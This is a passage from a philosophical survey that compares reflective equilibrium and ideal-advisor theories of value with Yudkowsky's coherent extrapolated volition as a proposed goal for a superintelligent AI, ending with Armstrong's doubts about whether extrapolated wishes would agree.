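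Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found even less agreement. In their model, ten thinkers consider cases one at a time. Each thinker's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, a thinker can override the intuition, change the central case, change the limit, or postpone the decision. The design ensures that every thinker reaches an equilibrium, but thinkers who started with different rules did not converge on even a handful of equilibria. Even thinkers who started with the same rule and intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order, could reach different equilibria because they dealt with conflicts differently.

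These thinkers never reconsider a case once they have classified it, which probably makes their early choices matter more than a real person's would. They also never talk to each other. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compared four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model and found that the results depended heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how often real people would agree. The percentages do show that people can follow a precise version of the method perfectly and still reach different results.

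The order in which real people consider cases can also affect their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers were vulnerable to such effects, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. Someone who knows about this can consider the cases in several orders, but that will help only if one answer is more stable than the others.

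The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that different equilibria are less of a threat than they seem. If Ben and Singer disagree, they can check whether they started with different judgments, considered different principles, or revised their views differently. One of them may then find a decision he now regrets. If neither does, Scanlon is willing to say that both views are equally justified. That is reasonable when two people hold the two views, but it doesn't help Ben decide how much to donate if he could reach either equilibrium himself.

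### Where a person starts

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that the method begins with whatever a person happens to believe, and that nobody has given a reason to think these beliefs credible. Making them agree with each other might only produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the objection more specific in 2010. Their example is a calm, well-informed and disinterested man who is confident that people are morally required to kill at random. His judgment meets Rawls's conditions, and he could follow the method perfectly and still hold it at the end. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only with judgments they are already justified in holding, but this means that much of the justification happens before the method begins.

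Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that the method can produce reasonable commitments without such a filter, and they would drop even Rawls's weaker one. They prefer to let doubtful judgments in and assess them along with everything else. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a supporting example. A man with far-right convictions is also somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, but has little confidence in either. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the start, as Rawls recommends, he loses the ones most likely to improve his view.

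This reply works well for people whose bad judgments conflict with something else they believe, but it doesn't help much with the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example if his other convictions support his belief. Defenders can compare him to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable conclusions despite apparently following scientific procedure. Scanlon also points out that we can agree that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that his principles are justified. Both points seem right, but accepting them means conceding that the method isn't enough on its own to show that a moral view is true or even reasonable.

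Some critics also find the method too conservative, because people who start with their own convictions may never move far from them. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically. A reader of Marx or Nietzsche could end up rejecting most of what she used to believe. In the formal model, the amount of change depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and nobody has shown what that weight should be. Too much would let people keep their prejudices, while too little would make them give up convictions just because they don't fit a tidy theory.

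When critics point out a source of error, defenders often answer that a person should take it into account while seeking equilibrium. Singer complains that a method able to absorb every objection is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees, but says the method still rules out declaring in advance that one class of judgments is beyond question or that another doesn't count. Kelly and McGrath want just such an advance restriction on judgments, so this part of the dispute is substantive.

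### Equilibrium and the three layers

Ana carried out part of the process when she concluded that she should eat less meat. This partial equilibrium resembles an endorsed value, since it comes from reflection she has done. A completed wide equilibrium resembles an idealised value, since it is what she would think if she had considered every relevant principle, argument and fact, which nobody has done.

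The resemblance is imperfect. Rafael values football but judges it worthless, so a perfect equilibrium among his judgments might leave out something he cares about. Harsanyi's patient Ron could reach a narrow equilibrium that includes his false belief about medicine B. A wide equilibrium would correct that belief only if he considered the medical evidence.

Revealed values enter the process only indirectly. Ana's weekly purchase of chicken isn't a judgment, so it has no weight unless she takes it as a sign that she doesn't fully believe her conclusion.

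### Evidence of value, or its source?

Suppose Ana did complete the process and concluded that eating chicken is wrong. On one view, her conclusion would be evidence that it is wrong. Whether it is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but a judgment that has survived so much criticism is more likely to be true. The philosopher David Brink combines reflective equilibrium with moral realism in this way. On another view, often called constructivism, the equilibrium makes the judgment correct, and there is no further fact that Ana could have missed. Idealising subjectivism makes a similar claim about what is valuable for a person.

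The method doesn't commit anyone to either view. Daniels presents it as an account of justification, which he contrasts with an account of truth. Rawls wrote in 1974 that it "is, if you wish, a kind of psychology". He had earlier compared it to working out the grammar behind a native speaker's sense of which sentences sound right. A linguist can describe that grammar without asking whether the speaker should have a different one. Someone who only wants to know what Ana values could use reflective equilibrium in the same way. Brandt's objection would then matter much less, because Ana's starting judgments would only have to be her own.

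If an equilibrium is only evidence that its judgments are correct, the random killer's equilibrium is misleading evidence. But if equilibrium makes judgments correct, he is right that he must kill at random, which is very hard to believe. A constructivist could avoid this by requiring everyone's equilibria to match, but the simulations give little reason to expect that they would. She could also limit her claim to what is good for the person who reaches the equilibrium. Even then, if Ana could reach two equilibria with different judgments about chicken, the constructivist would have to say which one counts or accept that there is no single answer.

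On the evidence view, conflicting equilibria would only show that at least one is mistaken and that Ana should be less sure of both. But someone who holds this view has to explain why judgments that fit together tend to be true. A scientist can explain how her instruments respond to what they measure, but it is much less clear how Ana's judgments about hens respond to facts about value that would hold whatever she thought. Ana has good reason to use her judgments, because she has nothing else to start from, but that is not a reason to think they are accurate.

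## Why define value by what an ideally informed self would want?

Idealising subjectivists think things are good for Ana because of her own attitudes to them. They deny that any values hold regardless of what she thinks, so they don't have to explain how she could detect such values.

But people often want things that do them no good, and may not want things that would benefit them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also supposes that he would love pineapple if he tried it, although he has no wish to. Most subjectivists therefore look to what a person would want if she were better informed. They think these idealised values make things good for her, rather than merely indicating what is good.

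### Observers and advisors

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an influential early version of the idea for morality, in which an act is right if any "ideal observer" would approve of it. Such an observer knows every fact except moral ones, can picture them all vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no strong passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were right. The observer is no particular person, which suits a judge of other people's disputes, but an observer without Ana's tastes can't say whether she would be better off with lentils or fish.

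In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's own desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind at times when they could affect the desire. Nobody may use praise, rewards or moral language to influence her. In Harsanyi's example, a man resents a stranger whose accent is like that of a bad teacher he once had. Under Brandt's test, he would remind himself whenever he felt the resentment that the stranger had done nothing to him. If the resentment faded, it was irrational. But Brandt would have to call it rational if it was too ingrained to fade, which seems too generous to deep-seated prejudices.

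Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, turns the improved self into an advisor. A traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, which in this case is clear liquids.

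Some philosophers idealise less than Railton, and others more. Lewis, who defined valuing as desiring to desire, asked in 1989 what people would value if they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. They would need an accurate idea of what it would be like, but not every fact about it. Michael Smith required more than knowledge. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recalls arguing in 1994 that a thing is desirable if people would want it when their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. They would be free of ignorance and error, and their desires would be fairly general and fit together, much as judgments do in reflective equilibrium. Smith added that everyone in this condition would have to want the same thing.

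Railton and Smith both treat the ideal self as an advisor rather than an example to copy. Smith argues for this using Watson's example of a squash player who is furious after losing. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player walks over, he will probably hit the winner. His fully rational self would therefore want him to leave the court at once, even though a fully rational player would have no need to leave, because he would lack the weakness that the actual player has to plan around.

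Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replies that a theory based on example can handle Smith's cases, and that a theory based on advice loses the link between a person's reasons and her own motivation. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, answers that the link survives because the advisor has to attend so closely to the actual person's psychology. The case of the squash player supports Tubert's answer, since the advice to leave makes sense only because of the player's temper.

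It is harder to say how the advisor should decide what to recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an advisor who has developed a fine palate by tasting many good wines. He wants expensive wine for himself, but not for his actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. The advice is sensible, but the advisor reached it by asking what would benefit the actual person, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent has the same problem, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone.

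Railton's instruction to imagine taking the actual person's place gives the advisor a reason to care without mentioning what is good. But in another of Shemmer's examples, the advisor has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He might want to be devout whoever's place he took. It is hard to see why this would make devotion good for his actual self, who has learned nothing that would make converting reasonable.

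### Can one mind take in every life?

Brandt asks people to represent the facts vividly. In 1988 David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that what they want may depend on which they use. Ana could learn about a poultry farm from a table of death rates, a film or a farmer's diary. All three might be accurate, yet the film could put her off chicken when the table hadn't. Showing her all three doesn't solve the problem, since someone has to decide how long she spends on each. Lewis could answer that the best representation conveys what a thing is like to experience. That works for pineapple but not for a death rate, which isn't like anything to experience, and it may not work for the life of a hen, which perhaps no human can imagine accurately.

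Sobel's earlier *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concerns whole lives. To fairly rank all the lives Ana could lead, an advisor has to know what each would be like from the inside. But if the advisor lives them one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

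The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, and her opinions will have varied between lives. She might have lived as a nun and as a stockbroker, and each time thought the other kind of life empty. When she remembers both, she has two conflicting opinions and no obvious way to choose between them. She could judge from whatever outlook she has at the end, but then the ranking would depend on that outlook.

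Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In Shemmer's summary, Rosati and Sobel both argue that a fully informed advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time. For instance, the advisor would have to find religion compelling to know what a devout life is like, and also find it absurd to know what finding it absurd is like. Rosati adds that Ana might ignore an advisor with so many strange experiences because the advisor is "not really her". But Rosati isn't sure how much this matters. She allows that Ana could accept the advice if the advisor's point of view addresses the concerns that made her want advice.

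Defenders reply that these critics demand too much. The writer Gwern surveys the debate in *Against utilitarianism*, where a commenter compares a day reading a good book with a day being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live through both to know which is better. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 master's thesis, proposed comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis from the same year, argued that an advisor could judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument fails once we allow the advisor to make mistakes.

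These replies should satisfy someone who only wants good advice. They are less useful to someone who defines what is good for Ana as whatever the advisor would want for her. If the advisor can prefer the wrong life, something other than the advisor's preference must make it wrong. A subjectivist could say that the advisor is wrong when she departs from what a perfectly informed advisor would want, but Sobel and Rosati deny that such an advisor is possible. The subjectivist would be safer accepting that some lives have no ranking. The theory could still imply that the day with the baboons is worse.

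Full information might also damage the person who receives it. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1990 that someone who vividly grasped what happens inside people as they digest food might no longer want to eat with others. Sobel thought that an advisor might go mad, or might find the actual person's life so limited that the advisor would wish that person dead. Gwern dismisses such worries as anthropomorphic, since a powerful enough mind needn't share human frailties. But the less human the advisor is, the more reason Ana has to say that the advisor isn't really her.

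If we required the advisor to stay sane, we would still have to decide which reactions count as damage. Suppose Gibbard's diner loses his appetite after vividly imagining digestion, and Ana loses hers after vividly imagining a slaughterhouse. Both are responding to accurate information. Most people would call the diner's reaction a neurosis, and many would call Ana's an insight. That distinction depends on a view about what deserves disgust, and Brandt had hoped to define rational desire without any such view.

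### Why clean the watch?

Even if a perfectly informed advisor were possible, a subjectivist would need a reason to consult one, as David Enoch objected in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to check that a watch is working before using it to tell the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to check it. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Ana if she is trying to detect what is good for her. But Enoch asks why, if her wants make things good for her, subjectivists don't just use the wants she already has.

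The objection applies only if the advisor's attitudes create value rather than just detect it. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) describe one way to draw this line, which counts a theory as subjective if it holds that attitudes with no independent warrant help ground a person's well-being.

Railton is a difficult case. He says that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus wants them for him because of those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay. If the chance of a certain rate of decay is one in five, a perfectly informed physicist will judge that it is, but the judgment doesn't make it so. Railton therefore seems able to say that he consults Lonnie-Plus for the same reason that people clean watches. But he picks out the facts that matter by asking which ones would affect what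 Lonnie-Plus wants. On his account, nothing else makes Lonnie's dehydration bad for him, so Enoch can ask why the wants of Lonnie-Plus should determine which facts matter.

One answer Enoch considers is that idealised desires give better results than actual ones, as with the woman and her sweetheart. He replies that a theory needs some reason behind it besides getting the right results, since people could invent many theories that do. Another answer, from Lewis, is that people already trust their desires more when they know what they are choosing. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent values to discover. But he allows that a theorist could accept that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this way, so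 Enoch has conceded a lot.

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) defends idealisation differently, arguing that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for a person, nobody could be mistaken about what was wrong for them, and there would be no point in reflecting. Joe Carlsmith similarly writes in *On the limits of idealized values* that a key aim of idealisation is to leave room for mistakes. These are good reasons to let what is good for Ana differ from what she wants now. But what she would want after a blow to the head also differs from what she wants now, so we still need a reason to define her good by what she would want if she were informed rather than by what she would want after the blow.

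Sobel offers such a reason. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. They have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case her toothpaste affects the first taste. They needn't know the answer in advance, or believe that one flavour is objectively best. They want her to know what each flavour is like before she chooses, and idealisation is meant to give a person the same kind of knowledge about other options.

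If wanting something makes it good for a person, subjectivists need to know whether she really wants it. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it is. The woman wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage is available. Her desire would be more truly for the actual marriage if she wanted it while knowing what it would be like.

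Enoch also thinks subjectivists have a special reason to use a person's actual desires, because they want her good to suit her as she actually is. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and parents tell children to try things because they might like them.

Sobel's explanation is most convincing when someone already has a desire and is wrong about its object. It is less convincing about pineapple, since Sobel has no desire for it that information could correct. Tasting it would give him a new desire, and it isn't obvious why a desire he doesn't have should determine what is good for him. He could say that he already wants pleasant tastes and that pineapple would provide one. But then he would only be learning how to get something he already wants. Donald Hubin's theory likewise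 counts only what people actually want for its own sake. On that theory, a person disappointed by getting what she asked for may never have wanted it for its own sake.

Enoch also asks Hubin why some actual desires should count and others not. That question seems easier to answer. If Lonnie wants milk only because he thinks it will settle his stomach, he loses his own reason for wanting it when he learns that it won't. Hubin can explain why the milk doesn't matter without appealing to an idealised Lonnie.

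Sobel's answer also justifies less idealisation than many theorists want. It gives subjectivists a good reason to want Ana to have a fuller and more accurate idea of what she is choosing. It doesn't explain why she should also be calmer, more coherent or better at reasoning, unless those changes help her to understand her options. And Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't give a person a perfect forecast of what her options would be like. His 1994 argument implies that nobody could have such a forecast for every life open to her.

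Enoch was not persuaded. In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he repeats that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all of those people's actual responses. Eden Lin argued in 2019 that subjectivists don't need to idealise at all, because they can use the attitude a person has in the situation where she gets the thing. Pineapple would be good for Sobel because he would like it when he ate it, and the marriage would be bad for the woman because she would come to dislike it. This handles both examples well, but it is less satisfactory for a woman who stays happily married because she never finds out that her husband despises her. Her attitude is favourable throughout, but she might well have rejected the marriage if she had known.

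Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play. He argues that subjectivism does require some idealisation, but not the usual kind.

Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument leads to a dead end. To justify idealising, he starts instead from the idea that an agent is something that can know what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. If that is correct, giving the ideal self true beliefs and good judgment about means only perfects abilities that any agent has, which would be a principled reason to idealise. But Smith also hopes to show that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements, and it is hard to see how so much could follow from such a minimal description of an agent. Even if it did, someone could ask why what is good for Ana should depend on what would make her a better agent.

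### Finding out what an informed self would want

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how anyone could know what an idealised self would want. David, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, although there is only boring news, and he doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. We might guess that a fully informed David would want him to go, but Zhuang sees a problem with each way of knowing this:

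- If we can tell only because we already know that music is good for David, the theory is circular.
- If we infer it from his present love of music, his good depends on what he already wants, and Railton meant it to be independent of that.
- If we infer it from the love of music he would have once he was fully informed, it isn't clear why that should matter to him now, when music may leave him cold.

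The charge of circularity rests on a confusion between how we find out that something is a value and what makes it a value. There could be a fact about what a fully informed David would want even if nobody could work it out. Zhuang's point about future tastes is more troubling, because it raises the same doubt as Sobel's pineapple example. In practice, Zhuang is right that a complete description of the festival wouldn't tell us whether David would enjoy it.

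Railton thinks people can learn what is good for them from experience, without consulting an ideal self. Lonnie gives in to his craving for milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and feels much better the next morning. After a few more trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help. Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than outsiders usually do, and to improve with experience. He also expects people with similar characters and circumstances to benefit from similar things, which would explain why it makes sense to ask others what they enjoyed.

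He admits that this kind of learning is unreliable, and that many people never discover some of their most important interests. It works best when the person feels the results quickly. Lonnie knew by the next morning that he felt better, but nobody can try twenty careers to find out which suits them. It works even less well for Ana's question about meat. She wouldn't feel any suffering her dinner caused a hen, so she could eat chicken for forty years without learning anything about it.

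For questions like hers, an observer has to predict how information would change what she wants. Small changes are the easiest to predict. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the fridge, so you bring lemonade because you think the friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Arbital lists the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton among the closest relatives of extrapolated volition, the idea behind Yudkowsky's proposal. Railton suggests that we might work out what a fully informed person would want by adding up many small changes like this. That depends on the order of the changes making no difference in the end, which he warns is a "big 'if'".

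We could also give Ana the information and see what happens, but informing people can affect them in other ways. Railton calls this a measurement problem. If she spends a week on a poultry farm, she will learn about hens, but she may also get very tired or make friends with the farmer. She could partly separate these influences by learning the same facts in other ways, such as from films, figures and a conversation with a vet. If she reached the same conclusion each time, it would be more likely to reflect what she learned about hens than how she learned it.

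Ana would still have to decide which changes in herself to accept as improvements. Rosati proposed in 1996 that idealised desires should count only if they arise under conditions that the actual person regards as authoritative when she is sober and aware. On that proposal, anyone trying to identify Ana's idealised values must first ask which versions of herself she would take advice from. She might trust one who had spent a week on the farm, but not one who had worked there for ten years and stopped noticing the birds.

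## What is coherent extrapolated volition?

An ideal advisor is an improved version of one person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same idea to everyone alive to work out what goal programmers should give an artificial intelligence far more capable than they are. If they gave it a list of moral rules, their own mistakes could become permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine instead predict what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act only where they would agree.

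### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but you know the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but in one sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". If you hand him A, you have done what he asked without helping him, like a doctor who gives Harsanyi's Ron the wrong medicine.

This case is easy because a Fred who knows where the diamond is would be almost the same as the real Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want a powerful AI to do. Fred would need years of education to answer. By then he might have rejected so many of his people's beliefs that today's Fred wouldn't recognise him. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. He wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though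 he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

Nobody can read a volition directly from a brain, so someone has to specify a procedure for predicting it. Calling a procedure "extrapolating volition" doesn't make it the right one. Yudkowsky remarks that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call that extrapolating Fred's volition.

### What each clause means

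Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The rest of the definition deals with disagreement and the choice of extrapolation method.

Fred's boxes illustrate "knew more". For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If she thought for another week, she would see and prefer a simple way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The phrase covers thinking more intelligently as well as for longer.

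The phrase "more the people we wished we were" concerns desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself it is because Steve hurts people, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Like Frankfurt, he gives weight to what people want to want, but he also asks what they would want once they had changed.

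Yudkowsky includes "had grown up farther together" because people shape each other. If we predicted Ana's views after fifty years alone, we would learn little about her views after fifty years among other people. The machine should therefore predict social influences too, especially those that make people kinder, though it might leave some out, such as the appeal of trashy television.

Two clauses limit where the machine may act. The predictions have to converge, so if humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, the machine should keep their options open. People's wishes also have to cohere. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild, confused preference of 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. In a remark on LessWrong's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the machine should act on the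 parts of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that those wishes will be coherent.

The last two clauses apply the method to itself. Before counting Fred's hatred, the machine has to find out whether Fred would want it counted. It can also rewrite or replace its own procedure if people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore presents CEV as a first step, a way to ask humanity what should come next.

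### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three ways in which a predicted wish can be a poor basis for action, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.

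Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to you as you are now. Fred would agree at once that he should have box B, so the distance is short. He might need a long education before he saw why he shouldn't kill Steve, so not killing Steve is a medium-distance volition. At long distance, he couldn't understand the prediction well enough to find it outrageous.

Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant. He gives no units or formula, so nobody could use them to work out whether a muddled wish at short distance should outweigh a clear one at medium distance. They do support his practical advice that people who want to help a friend should stay at short distance, because people predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks the helper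 should defer to the friend.

### When to act and when to stop

The machine needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Mistakenly banning one narrow set of futures usually does less harm than mistakenly steering humanity into one, because a ban leaves nearly all other futures open.

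The distinction between bans and orders is hard to maintain when bans accumulate. If our wiser selves objected to keeping hens in cages, the machine could ban cages. If they also objected to barns and then to fields, the three bans together would amount to an order to stop keeping hens, even though each ban needed only the lower level of agreement.

If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down, and must not guess. Yudkowsky wants this failure to be visible because a forced answer would look like humanity's wish when humanity had none. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense.

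Arbital is less willing to accept that. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should keep them from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. But if the procedure finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably defined volition badly and should try again. Retrying is reasonable in such an extreme case, but someone who retries after every unwelcome answer will eventually get a welcome one by luck. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

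Yudkowsky says in the essay that he changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He reasoned that if every change needed wide agreement and compromise, people might never replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He decided that the rules about how much agreement to require were optional, and suited to a world in which people had chosen to go on living under CEV. He also called the essay "already obsolete". *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Roger Dearnaley, 2025) repeats the common claim that Yudkowsky considered CEV itself obsolete almost immediately. His actual statement was narrower, though he did add that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Arbital still describes CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligent machine, but only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals, and not for their first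 attempt.

### A theory of what "right" means

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky says that CEV would have no moral authority and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. A separate page on Arbital develops the extrapolation of one person's volition into a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, when Ana asks whether it is right to eat chicken, she is asking what verdict a certain function, or fixed rule, gives for that situation. The function starts from everything she values now. It also includes the arguments that could change her mind and her standards for telling a good argument from something that would merely change her mind, such as a flashing pattern that scrambled her brain. She can't calculate the function, so she can be unsure or mistaken about what is right.

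The main analogy compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. Suppose there are six. No apple has a label saying "six", but people can miscount them and correct themselves, and there would be six even if nobody looked. If Ana took a pill that made her see seven, there would still be six. Similarly, a pill that made her think it right to murder children wouldn't make it right. The mind she has now fixes what she means by "right", even when she imagines having a different one. After taking the pill, she would just want something other than what is right.

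This handles the pill well, but the analogy is imperfect because everyone who counts apples uses the same function, whereas Arbital ties "right" to one person at one moment. If Ana says that eating chicken is wrong and Ben says that it isn't, they may be talking about different functions, in which case both could be correct and they wouldn't really disagree. Arbital accepts this result for a machine that wants only paperclips, since the machine doesn't care what is right and so isn't mistaken about it. The result is much harder to accept in Ben's case. To avoid it, a defender would have to show that Ana's and Ben's functions are nearly the same, so the theory needs much the same agreement between people as CEV does.

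The philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument also applies. If "good" meant "what I would want on extrapolation", it would be pointless to ask whether what I would want on extrapolation is good. But the question seems sensible, so the two can't mean the same. Arbital replies that the two could still be the same, though a person might need a great deal of thought to see it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to heat, which is the disordered motion of particles even though imagining particles bouncing around doesn't make anyone feel warm.

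The reply shows that an open question isn't enough to refute the theory, but not that the theory is true. Physicists can explain how moving particles melt ice and warm a cold spoon, so they have good grounds for saying that the motion is heat. The case for extrapolated volition is that it preserves most of what people already believe about right and wrong, including that they can be mistaken and can learn. According to Arbital, though, it doesn't preserve everything, since many people feel that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone.

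### How CEV differs from reflective equilibrium

Arbital lists reflective equilibrium, along with ideal advisor theories, among the closest antecedents of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The table compares the clauses of CEV with the nearest features of reflective equilibrium.

| Clause of CEV | Nearest feature of reflective equilibrium | What CEV changes |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | In wide equilibrium, a person considers relevant facts and theories | The machine can use facts that no person knows |
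| Thought faster | Ideally, a person considers every plausible principle and argument | The machine predicts the result, so nobody has to do the thinking |
| Were more the people we wished we were | A person relies on judgments she makes when calm and disinterested | Her desires and character change as well as her judgments |
| Had grown up farther together | None, since a person can do it alone | Predicted contact with other people affects the result |
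| Extrapolation converges | The same person may be able to reach several equilibria | The machine leaves options open where predictions diverge |
| Wishes cohere | One person's judgments and principles fit together | Many people's wishes fit together |
| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | A person can revise her standards for good judgment | The machine can replace the whole procedure |

CEV borrows from reflective equilibrium the idea that people can correct their values by standards they already hold, without first knowing which values are correct. But in reflective equilibrium, coherence means that one person's judgements and principles fit together, while in CEV it means that different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Two people could each be in perfect equilibrium and want incompatible things, and a crowd of people with muddled values could still agree that they don't want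 to die.

Coherent extrapolated volition also starts from more of the person than reflective equilibrium does. Yudkowsky would have the machine start from the whole mind, including emotions, so it would at least consider Rafael's love of football, which an equilibrium among his judgments might leave out.

People who leave the thinking to a machine can miss the reasons for its conclusions. When Ben works through the case of the drowning child, he learns why he should have given money away. If a machine only told him that he would reach that conclusion, he would have evidence about his idealised values but no new reason to act on them. Yudkowsky, who sees a similar danger, doesn't want the machine to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because he thinks they should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their volitions for answers.

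Reflective equilibrium also doesn't specify how to act while people disagree. A person can keep revising her views all her life, but a machine with great power has to do something in the meantime, even if that means shutting itself down.

### Would people agree?

Yudkowsky expects some agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which knowing more would remove, or on impulses that people would like to lose. He also suggests that hateful wishes tend to cancel out, while loving wishes add up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes support each other.

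In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued the opposite, that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate. The ideologies of a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian have very little effect on whether they are polite to their neighbours, and rather more on how they vote. But if each of them could redesign the universe, ideology would determine nearly everything, and each one's paradise might be hell for the others. Armstrong concludes that it would be better to find out what people agree on first and extrapolate from that.

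One reply in the comments is that extrapolation needn't encourage this kind of grand theorising. The machine would predict what the Christian would choose, in concrete situations that people would have to live in, if he expected the consequences it predicts. It wouldn't tell him that God doesn't exist and record his angry response. This is a good answer where the ideology rests on false expectations, but it doesn't help if two people foresee the same world in full detail and only one of them likes it.

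Armstrong's alternative, agreeing first and extrapolating afterwards, risks starting from a mistaken agreement. The ancient Greeks, for example, might have agreed to value glorious deaths in battle, and extrapolation would then have to undo that agreement. The simulations of reflective equilibrium give each side some support, since reflection made the imaginary thinkers' views compatible more often but still left most pairs in conflict.

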